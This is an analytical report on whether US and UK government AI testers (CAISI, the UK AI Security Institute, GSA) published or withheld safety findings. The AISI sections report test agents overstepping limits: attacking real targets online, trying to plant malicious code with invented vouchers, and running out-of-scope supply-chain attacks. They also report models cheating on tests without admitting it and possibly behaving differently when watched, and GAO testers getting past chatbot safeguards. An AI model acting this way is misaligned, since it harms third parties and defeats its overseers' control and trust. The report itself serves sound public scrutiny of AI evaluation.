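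Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, on 26 June to object. His office published the letter four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd supported the order's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise. He asked the White House to let the centre work alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible", publish its research, which he said helped outside researchers and companies understand new models.

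ABC News reports that Congress first asked about the halt in August. Budd's letter shows that at least one senator had asked by late June, so the August date may refer to a separate inquiry.

Budd's letter gives the centre's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as its examples of useful publications. He valued them because they compared Chinese models with American ones and helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The letter is therefore not quite a call for openness about American AI, since a government could publish reports like these and never release a bad result about an American company.

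OpenAI also wanted the centre to keep its role and talked to administration officials about preserving its power. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the centre could do sophisticated testing and had good relationships with leading companies. This support does not necessarily mean that OpenAI wanted the centre's reports published.

### The framework that the government won't release

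The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by 1 August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the text was still unreleased. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued four federal bodies to obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act.

Besides objecting to the missing document, the group complains that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products and which customers could have them, without legislation authorising it. Allen (2026) made this argument on the group's behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, and also said that this administration had used regulatory power to play companies off against one another. If that happened here, a company could hardly prove that officials had treated it worse than a rival, because nobody could compare its treatment with the rules. The White House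 answers that the framework is voluntary, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse.

TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reported that a White House spokesperson defended the secrecy in September by saying the government wouldn't broadcast material to everyone just because it was unclassified. This is a weaker justification than national security, because it amounts to saying that officials may keep ordinary government records private if they prefer to, which freedom-of-information laws exist to prevent.

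In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for companies in a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the "trusted partners", and the legal authority for the scheme. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides that month. But on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small website about AI, summarises the government's letter and its list of the records.

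| Withheld records | Pages | Dates | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and protection for internal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Protection for internal advice |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which partners may have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security, the 2015 law, and commercial confidentiality |

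The government has a fairly good argument for withholding the emails. It says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists, and a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool might also interest someone who wants to steal it. The government also says it can't separate out even one releasable passage from the seven-page framework, which is harder to judge. Some of those pages may describe sensitive tests, but others presumably explain how a company joins, how long a review takes and who decides.

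Officials were telling companies about approved partners from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework document, so the government seems to have been running the process before it had finished writing the rules. It cited the draft executive order as the scheme's legal authority, but also refused to release that order.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds. Even a complete victory for Protect Democracy would not require the centre to release its unpublished evaluations, because the narrowed request covers the rules for testing and not the results.

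### Moving the centre closer to the White House

In September Trump began to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the centre became CAISSI. He also asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. His administration hasn't said how it will check whether they comply.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists its leaders as the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The list includes nobody from NIST or the Commerce Department.

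A week later, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the story. An unnamed White House official told The Information that the move was needed because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. An unnamed senior Commerce official said that six months earlier, which would have been April, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

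On 8 November the Associated Press published its account of informal reporting to the White House, citing two former officials who wanted anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. The arrangement may be the one that The Information described or a looser version of it. The sources for one account defend the change and those for the other are worried about it, but both groups say the White House has taken closer control. Their agreement makes the claim fairly believable, although no public document sets out that control.

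The accounts don't establish why the White House wants control of the centre. The Associated Press reported a view that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding than its current $10 million a year. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, saw the change as part of an effort to treat model safety as a national security matter. In his view, this provides a justification for secrecy and pushes aside AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

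Informal reporting lines make it harder to find out later why a finding disappeared. A formal superior has to sign documents, which an inspector general can request. If a White House aide phones a centre official to say that a report should wait, the official may comply without either of them writing anything down. No one has alleged that this happened, but it would be difficult to discover if it had.

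### Results for Chinese and American models

The centre published little about American models even before the June order. Edwards reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. In a June copy of NIST's list of the centre's posts, every evaluation of a named model since 2025 is of a DeepSeek model. The centre published one in September 2025, with "shortcomings and risks" in its title, and another, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. Under Biden, the institute had published tests it ran with its British counterpart on American models that weren't yet on the market.

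NIST has also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, which isn't on the June list. The assessment may well have come out after the halt. If so, the halt either had exceptions or didn't fully apply to Chinese models, and it would look less like a general security precaution.

Some of the centre's findings about American models reached the public through the companies. CyberScoop covered OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their work with government testers, and mentioned a weakness that let researchers take over another user's AI agent half the time. These disclosures are useful, but a company chooses which tests to describe and usually waits until it has fixed the problem, so readers can't tell how typical the published results are.

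The centre's different treatment of Chinese and American models has innocent explanations. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the centre can test them without the company's permission and owes it no confidentiality. American companies submit their unreleased models voluntarily and might stop if the centre published the results. The centre also has instructions to look for threats in foreign AI.

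Even so, a body that publishes the weaknesses of foreign products and stays quiet about domestic ones gives the public a distorted picture. If the centre found the same flaw in a Chinese model and an American one, a hospital choosing between them would read only about the flaw in the Chinese model and might buy the American one. The centre wouldn't have said anything false, and its staff might have tested both models equally well. One would expect such selective publication from a centre that has to promote American AI as well as measure it, and the pattern was in place before anyone ordered a halt.

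### Competing explanations for the silence

The administration's best argument is that models had become more capable. By the spring of 2026, according to the Journal, models such as Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, and this had thrown the government's hands-off policy into disarray. A detailed public assessment of such a model could tell a criminal which system to use and what to use it for. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston described Trump's AI agenda as a "whole-of-government effort", and it makes some sense for agencies with experience of secret work to lead it. It also helps the administration's case a little that the halt came as the government was setting up a new testing process, and that none of the reports about the halt mention a particular bad result that officials wanted to hide.

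A security reason for withholding the dangerous parts of a report doesn't necessarily justify withholding the rest. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published covert tests of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Its investigators got past the safeguards on all four and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* explains that the GAO left out the prompts and methods, and didn't say which platform had produced which detailed result. The GAO also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for the results to be statistically significant. The GAO tested products already on sale, while the testing centre often sees unreleased models whose weaknesses may be more sensitive. But the GAO's report shows that a government body can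 tell the public about a serious failure without explaining how to repeat it.

Rivalry between officials might be enough to explain the halt, without security concerns or embarrassment. Some administration officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over model testing, and resented an order that seemed to give the centre's existing work to a new group. The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Official documents offer some support for this reading. Under Biden, the testing institute chaired a national security taskforce that included the NSA and CISA, according to NIST. Executive Order 14409 put those two agencies and the Treasury in charge of the new tests. A national security memo from the same period named security officials in its section on AI threats and left out the centre.

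But rivalry doesn't explain everything that happened later. By October the White House was planning to have the centre's senior officials report to Cairncross and Kratsios, so Cairncross had largely won. If the halt had only been a way to win that contest, he could have let the centre publish again under his supervision, but a month later it still wasn't publishing. The Commerce official's account also complicates the rivalry explanation. If Lutnick had invited Cairncross to help run the centre in April, Cairncross would have had less need to fight for it in June, though the official may have preferred to describe a defeat as an invitation.

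The officials behind the halt wanted security to count for more in model evaluation, so the June order is a poor fit for the simplest version of production pressure, in which officials silence testers so that companies can release products faster. The warning that overzealous testing could slow deployment came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House, and it applied to testing by any agency. Some analysts thought the new process might itself delay releases.

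Political pressure is more plausible. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", and an official report that an American model was dangerous would contradict him. That gave officials a motive to stay silent, but even the Journal's unnamed sources don't say that officials acted on it. The evidence of political motives is more direct for the ARIA report, which several insiders said was withheld because of the incoming administration.

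The pause may also have been less planned than these explanations suggest. Since the start of 2025, the centre has changed leadership several times and its name twice, and staff have left. Sedley's inquiry into missing British research found more disorganisation than conspiracy, and a small agency in this state could easily fail to restart its publications after a temporary halt. Disorganisation might explain why a pause meant to last while officials implemented an order was still in force five months later, though it can't explain the original instruction.

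The centre's unpublished reports would help to decide between these explanations. The reports may show that American models are dangerous, that they are reasonably safe, or that the centre's tests are too crude to tell. The last possibility gets too little attention. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only whether an agent completed its task, such as booking a flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way. Without the reports, outsiders can't tell whether the centre's methods have the same problem.

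According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, New York launched the first state-run AI testing programme in November 2026, with more than 80 scientists, but the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly. It therefore can't replace a federal centre that sees models before release.

Congress is better placed to find out what the centre knows, because a committee can read sensitive reports in private. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised wide-ranging investigations of technology companies and their ties to the White House. Some lawmakers also want to establish the centre in law. A committee could request the 40 or more evaluations from before the halt and learn whether the centre was withholding unfavourable findings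 about American models before anyone told it to stop publishing.

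## The UK AI Security Institute and its record of publishing

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. The institute had set AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) to attack a simulated computer network, but some had used their internet connection to target real people and organisations. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. In August it published an account that named the companies behind the models and listed its own mistakes.

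AISI does much the same work as the American testing centre, which had stopped publishing its assessments that June. The UK government also wants AI to succeed, which raises the questions of why AISI kept publishing and whether it would do so if the results embarrassed ministers.

### The August incident report

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions that the testers hadn't authorised. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how the models behave elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one connected effort and some agents reused what earlier ones had left online.

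In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the companies' filters against cyberattacks, so the results don't describe products on sale. AISI also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. In some runs, a faulty task description had made the task seem impossible without breaking the rules. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, so AISI took up to three days to notice it. It then began checking past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, a search that an agency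 worried about its reputation could easily have skipped.

OpenAI published its own account, which attributes the other 17 actions to "another lab". AISI's report names Anthropic.

### Tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor

In September AISI reported on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested in a simulation before release, again with the filters off. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people then install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally attacked these targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer.

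The main limitation of the results, according to AISI, was that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it. AISI also said that information from earlier incidents was useful for assessing models but couldn't reveal new kinds of failure, and it called finding those "an urgent and open technical question". In effect, AISI acknowledged that its tests miss some failures, though it couldn't say how many.

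Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another simulation, which ranked the two newer models in the opposite order, with 34 of the more serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be right because the tests looked for different behaviour, but a customer who saw only the second result would have thought Astra was the safer model.

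AISI's next major result came on 1 December. It had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The typical attempt cost $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats AISI published with the result, including that the network had no human defenders and that a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

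The September report is the better evidence of independence, because a company would not want customers to hear that its model attacks things it was told to leave alone. It may not mind a government saying that the model is unusually capable, even at hacking.

Both reports came out after the models they covered. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and AISI published its report on the 28th. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the market for two weeks when the December findings appeared, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. These delays were short, and a company may need some of that time to improve its safeguards, but early customers had to decide whether to use the models without AISI's full account.

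AISI has also published evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the American centre's June list of recent evaluations named only Chinese models. In late July, AISI posted a joint evaluation with the American centre, which found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed leading American models at hacking. The American halt therefore seems to have allowed the publication of at least some results about Chinese models.

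### What may protect the institute

According to Transformer, AISI has more than three times the staff of its American counterpart and a much larger budget. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that the 2026 Budget added £500 million for cyber defence, testing advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI will get only part of this, but the government would find it awkward to silence its testers when it has just publicised its spending on AI testing.

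Good testers are also useful to the companies they criticise. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none that the American centre found. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes a weakness that British and American government testers found in Claude in 2025. It was so severe that Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards instead of patching them. A company that gets such help has a reason to keep sending models for testing, even if it dislikes some of the publicity.

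AISI's links across government may also make its findings harder to suppress. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the security design of Zero Energy and published its own advice alongside the results. A minister who wanted to suppress that finding would have had to persuade two agencies to keep quiet. AISI's interim director in mid-2026 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency.

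Britain also has no large AI developer of its own to shield, since Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. A harsh report therefore does little damage to British industry, while the American centre has to judge companies that its government wants to win. AISI may become less protected from pressure to soften its findings. In April 2026 the government launched a £500 million fund to invest in domestic AI firms, and Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the Cabinet Office, AISI's new parent department, now shares control of the fund.

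### Ministers and companies can still cut it off

AISI has no statute, so a prime minister can reorganise it without asking Parliament. In July 2026, days after taking office, Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* shows that responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI across the public sector moved there at the same time. A new taskforce in the centre of government is also meant to "unlock" AI's opportunities for growth.

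AISI therefore still sits in a department that promotes AI, and it may now be closer to that work than before. If it found a serious flaw in a model that civil servants use, the same department would be responsible both for getting civil servants to use AI and for the staff reporting the flaw.

AISI depends on companies for access to their models. In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The evidence suggests this was not retaliation, although AISI had blamed an Anthropic model for most of the unauthorised actions a month earlier. AISI wrote in a published letter that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also cites reports that the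 White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list them all, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. He also acknowledged that access to another country's technology may not be permanent. Britain has no domestic developer to shield, but this also gives it little leverage when a foreign company or government refuses access.

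Ministers have discussed stronger laws, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that Narayan's October plans contained "no obligation on AI developers". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes the institute's criticism that even incident reporting was only under consideration.

It is also unclear whether AISI's agreements let companies review its findings before publication. CyberScoop's account of the 2025 work with OpenAI lists what the company gave AISI, including unreleased safeguards and models with their protections removed, but doesn't mention review rights. It would be reasonable to let companies correct errors or remove attack details, but a right to veto or indefinitely delay a report would undermine AISI's independence. AISI could settle the question by publishing the terms of its agreements.

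### The 2025 renaming

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its scientists would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said they were not looking into freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse.

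Kyle insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change. But McKeon (2025), in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*, pointed out that when Rishi Sunak founded it in 2023, he gave it a broader remit, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said that its focus had been on security from the start. None of the titles on its blog from before the renaming mentions bias or discrimination, which gives his claim some support. The institute also kept studying some social questions after the renaming, including whether chatbots misinform voters.

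The renaming looks like agenda-setting rather than suppression, because ministers publicly announced what AISI would not study and nobody seems to have had a finding to hide. Outsiders know they cannot infer anything from AISI's silence about bias, and they can ask someone else to study it. But few others can test models before release, so some problems that AISI ignores may go unexamined until the public is using the models.

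Ministers who decide what an institute studies can also avoid embarrassing results that way, so they have less need to interfere with what it publishes. In January 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had told his ministers to make AI adoption and growth a top priority. Evidence that an AI tool discriminated could slow adoption and embarrass a ministry that had bought it. There is no sign that this was the motive for renaming the institute, but the change would still have spared ministers such evidence.

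### Research on alignment

The narrower remit still covered alignment research. In February 2026 AISI announced that the Alignment Project, a coalition that funds such research, had chosen its first 60 projects and raised £27 million in total. AISI's own researchers have tested methods for catching models that deliberately underperform and studied whether models would sabotage safety research. In May AISI published a report on how people might lose the ability to oversee AI systems.

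Some of this work casts doubt on AISI's own methods. In July AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. A tester who checks only the final answer may therefore credit a model with a skill it lacks.

AISI made its bluntest public statement about the difficulty of alignment in a letter to Burnham in November. It wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes AISI's belief, which AISI called highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham quoted this finding to a parliamentary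 committee and asked AISI to publish the letter, though a government in a hurry might have wanted to bury it.

Burnham had good reason to do so, because an alarming letter from government scientists helped his case for an international agreement on AI safety, which he planned to put at the top of the agenda when Britain chaired the G20 in 2027. The May report on losing oversight of AI is better evidence of independence, although it got less attention. AISI published it while Starmer was still prime minister, even though he had repeatedly said that economic growth would depend partly on AI (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*).

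Neither the press accounts of the American halt nor the coverage of AISI's 2026 reports describes a government body suppressing a finding about how hard alignment is. The nearest American case, the unpublished red-teaming report, concerned ways around safeguards. The lack of such accounts is weak reassurance, because outsiders may never hear of a project that an agency ends early. By announcing 60 of its projects, AISI has made them harder to cancel quietly, since anyone can check in a few years which have led to publications. Its unannounced internal projects are harder to track.

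### Has the institute embarrassed its own ministers?

A sceptic might say that AISI has faced little pressure to suppress its findings because it publishes bad news about American companies, which does British ministers little harm and makes their institute look valuable.

AISI's disclosure of the July incident is the best evidence against this. Agents running on its systems had tried to deceive members of the public, days after AISI moved into the prime minister's department. But AISI could hardly have kept the incident quiet. The software maintainer had already seen the malicious code, and AISI had to contact GitHub, the website where the project was hosted, and others affected. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed similar incidents in July, which made it easier for AISI to admit its own. AISI deserves credit for how much it admitted, but the report is weak evidence of how it would handle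 a failure that nobody outside had noticed.

AISI was also more forthcoming than ministers about losing access to Mythos 5.1. When journalists asked about the Financial Times story, the Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to collaborate closely with Anthropic, while AISI's letter acknowledged that it didn't have the model. Hogarth has criticised ministers directly, warning in July that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. The criticism took some independence, but it was an opinion about management rather than a test result.

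Other evidence favours the sceptic. When AISI published its first report on trends in advanced AI in December 2025, DSIT's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, celebrated "huge strides" in safeguards. It said that testers now needed several hours to find a general way around a model's safety rules, up from minutes. The same paragraph said that they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Ministers hid neither result and had no need to, because they could emphasise the favourable one.

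AISI has also been slower to answer questions than to publish reports. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee complained, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request and had then proposed a date when members would be away. The July incident may explain some of the delay. But AISI chooses the subjects it publishes on, so its reports can't replace questions from a committee, which can ask about subjects the institute left out.

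None of the titles on AISI's blog describes a test of an AI system that a ministry uses to make decisions about the public. Other bodies may be better placed to run such tests, and AISI's remit focuses on the most advanced models. The objection therefore mostly stands. AISI's independence would face a harder test if it found that an AI system used across the civil service was unsafe, and the Cabinet Office had to decide whether to let AISI publish the finding.

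## The federal safety assessment of Grok

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys technology for US federal agencies. Its testers concluded that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, wasn't safe enough for general federal use. By the time warnings about Grok reached the White House, any agency could already buy it from GSA's list for 42 cents. The Pentagon then agreed to use it in classified systems.

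### How GSA was meant to approve models

In 2025 GSA set up an AI safety team. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described the team's work that August in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. The team tested "families" of related models, such as Grok 3 and Grok 4, on standard sets of tests for performance and harm. It ran each model without a system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers), then with one, and then with one meant to provoke bad behaviour. A safety board would review the results and say whether the family met its standards.

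Approved models could go on USAi, a website where federal employees try out models before their agencies buy them. One official told FedScoop that GSA would act as a "curator of sorts".

The officials who supervised this work were also responsible for buying and promoting AI. Under *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025), the EDGE Board decides how much AI risk GSA will accept. Whitman may have meant this board when he spoke of a safety board. It has about 20 members, including the head of GSA's buying arm or a deputy. Whitman, who was also chief data officer, co-chaired it while leading GSA's efforts to speed up the use of AI. GSA therefore had a mild form of dual mandate, though one buyer among about 20 members can't control the board. The plan also promised joint evaluations with the government's AI testing centre at NIST, and the centre later agreed to support GSA's work.

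GSA's production goal was to get AI into use across government quickly and at low prices. Its OneGov programme, which began in April 2025, negotiates a single offer for all agencies, and OpenAI was charging agencies $1 a year for ChatGPT. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* explains that technology companies use such prices to make agencies dependent on a product before charging more.

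### A deal dropped and then signed

GSA staff met xAI representatives on 4 June 2025 and seemed close to an agreement. In July Grok praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". Someone had apparently added an instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims. xAI apologised and blamed a software update.

GSA then dropped the deal. Two people told WIRED they believed Grok's hateful posts were the reason, according to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. Belanger (2025), in *US government agency drops Grok after MechaHitler backlash, report says*, writes that GSA's leaders had allegedly rushed staff to make Grok available before abruptly changing their minds. When USAi opened to other agencies in August, it didn't include Grok. A GSA spokesperson said that the pace of approvals depended on its evaluation standards and on "the need to revolutionize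 our federal workforce technology". By that account, safety testing wasn't the only factor in how quickly models were approved.

Six weeks later, on 25 September, GSA signed with xAI after all. Agencies could buy Grok for 42 cents until March 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) reports that this was the lowest price and longest term of any OneGov agreement. xAI also promised to provide engineers to help agencies adopt Grok. GSA (2025) presented wide access to advanced AI as essential to fulfilling Trump's promise that America would "win the global AI race".

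An unnamed GSA official said in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* that the safety team had tried to reproduce Grok's July behaviour, looked for its cause and tested for systematic bias. According to the official, the team passed the results to chief data officer Whitman's office, which decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines. The article's subheading credits the safety team with that decision, so it may overstate how positive the testers were about Grok.

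Even after signing, GSA kept Grok off USAi, its own trial site, because it was still running safety tests, according to Fast Company's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok*. GSA was selling the chatbot to other agencies at the same time.

### What the testers found

GSA's later report was much harsher. Its main conclusion, according to a Wall Street Journal account repeated in The News International's *Elon Musk's Grok faces scrutiny from federal agencies amid Pentagon-Anthropic standoff*, was that Grok 4 fell short of the "safety and alignment expectations" for general use in government. GSA's testers called Grok sycophantic (too eager to please its user) and easy to corrupt with biased data. They considered the resulting risks elevated and hard to manage.

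The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) quotes another passage from the report, which says Grok's failures went beyond unusual cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". An unguarded configuration is presumably one without a protective system prompt or filters. An agency could add those, so the report doesn't rule out using Grok safely. But a product for general use has to be reasonably safe even in offices that set it up badly.

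This may also explain why GSA approved Grok in September and later rejected it. Grok might have been acceptable within strict guidelines but unsuitable for general use. Further testing may also have revealed problems that the first round missed, or the unnamed official may have made the early results sound better than they were. If the approval did depend on guidelines, buyers needed to know what those were.

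The quoted passages give no failure rates and no scores for other models, so they don't show how much worse Grok was. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the GAO's covert tests exposed weaknesses in Grok's main rivals too. But GSA offered models from Anthropic, Google and Meta on USAi while safety concerns kept Grok off it, so GSA staff apparently thought Grok was less safe than those models.

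Other parts of the government had worried about Grok earlier. In November 2024 the National Security Agency (NSA) did a classified review of several language models. People familiar with the review told the Journal that the NSA found security concerns with Grok that it didn't find with other models, including Claude, and that this deterred parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. The NSA has not made those concerns public, and it reviewed an older version of Grok. The Pentagon's AI office also declined to use Grok under Biden, partly because xAI had done too little red-teaming and made it hard to trace the model's training data.

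More recent government reviewers told the Journal that Grok was unusually vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on. That fits the GSA report's finding about biased data. This agreement makes the GSA finding more believable, although the public knows about most of these reviews only through unnamed sources in one newspaper story. Those sources also said Grok was good at playing the enemy in war games.

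### Warnings, a logo and classified access

GSA's head, Ed Forst, warned White House officials about Grok in late December 2025 and early January 2026, according to The Insider's Russian-language summary of a *Wall Street Journal* story. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, learned of the concern and contacted a senior xAI executive. The executive told her that the company was working on the problems, and The Insider reports that this satisfied her.

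A Bulgarian summary, Dnes.bg's *Grok на Мъск ще бъде използван от Пентагона въпреки опасенията за безопасността*, gives a different reason. It says that Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's buying arm, reassured Wiles by saying that the government's version of Grok was separate from the public one. Grok was then in trouble for making sexualised images of real people, including children. A separate version might well have avoided that scandal, but it wouldn't necessarily have been less sycophantic. Gruenbaum was not a neutral judge, though his assurance may still have been right. He had praised the xAI agreement when GSA announced it, and Dnes.bg reports that he had joined GSA through Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. Neither summary mentions Wiles hearing from the testers.

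GSA suspended Grok for its own employees for several months, The Insider reports, while the 42-cent offer to other agencies remained open.

Early in 2026, GSA officials were told to put xAI's logo on USAi, though the Journal doesn't say who told them. The site displayed the logo but offered no xAI model, largely because of safety concerns, according to people familiar with the matter. The logo may have been a placeholder for a model that GSA expected to approve soon, but a federal employee who saw it could reasonably have assumed that Grok had passed GSA's evaluation. Gruenbaum told the Journal that GSA rigorously evaluates models, had followed its procedures and was determined "to keep it on schedule".

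On 23 February Axios reported that the Pentagon had agreed to allow Grok in classified systems, including those used for intelligence analysis, weapons development and battlefield operations. Claude had been the only model available in those systems. Anews' *Pentagon, Musk's xAI reach agreement to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused this condition, mainly over concerns about mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and xAI accepted it. The Pentagon therefore had a reason to choose Grok that was unrelated to its safety test results.

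Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, resigned about two weeks before the Journal's story of 27 February. People familiar with his decision said he was partly concerned that safety had become an afterthought in the push to expand AI. His team had written memos questioning Grok's safety and sent them up the chain of command. When the Journal asked him for comment, Johnson pointed to a post in which he praised his staff and said they had continually faced "impossible situations". The post is consistent with the anonymous account but doesn't confirm it.

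Musk and xAI didn't respond to the Journal. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department was excited to have xAI, which he called one of America's "national champion" AI companies, and looked forward to deploying Grok. In the quoted statement, he didn't dispute the findings or explain why the Pentagon accepted the risk.

### Was the finding hidden or overruled?

Officials overrule a finding when they know about it and go ahead anyway, which is different from hiding it. Much of the evidence about Grok suggests overruling, but this depends on whose decision one examines.

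| Who | What they reportedly knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| GSA's leaders | The testers' report | Kept Grok off USAi but left it on sale |
| White House chief of staff | Forst's warning | Contacted xAI and accepted the assurances she received |
| Pentagon officials | Johnson's memos and, in some offices, the NSA's conclusion | Approved classified use |
| Other agencies | The price and, later, the logo | Could buy Grok for 42 cents |

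Officials can legitimately overrule testers, because testers measure risks and somebody else has to weigh those risks against the benefits. The Pentagon might decide, for example, that a sycophantic model is acceptable for war games on a closed network, and that wouldn't contradict GSA's conclusion about general federal use. But an official who overrules testers should be able to say what the benefit is and how the department will control the risk, and Parnell explained neither in his statement.

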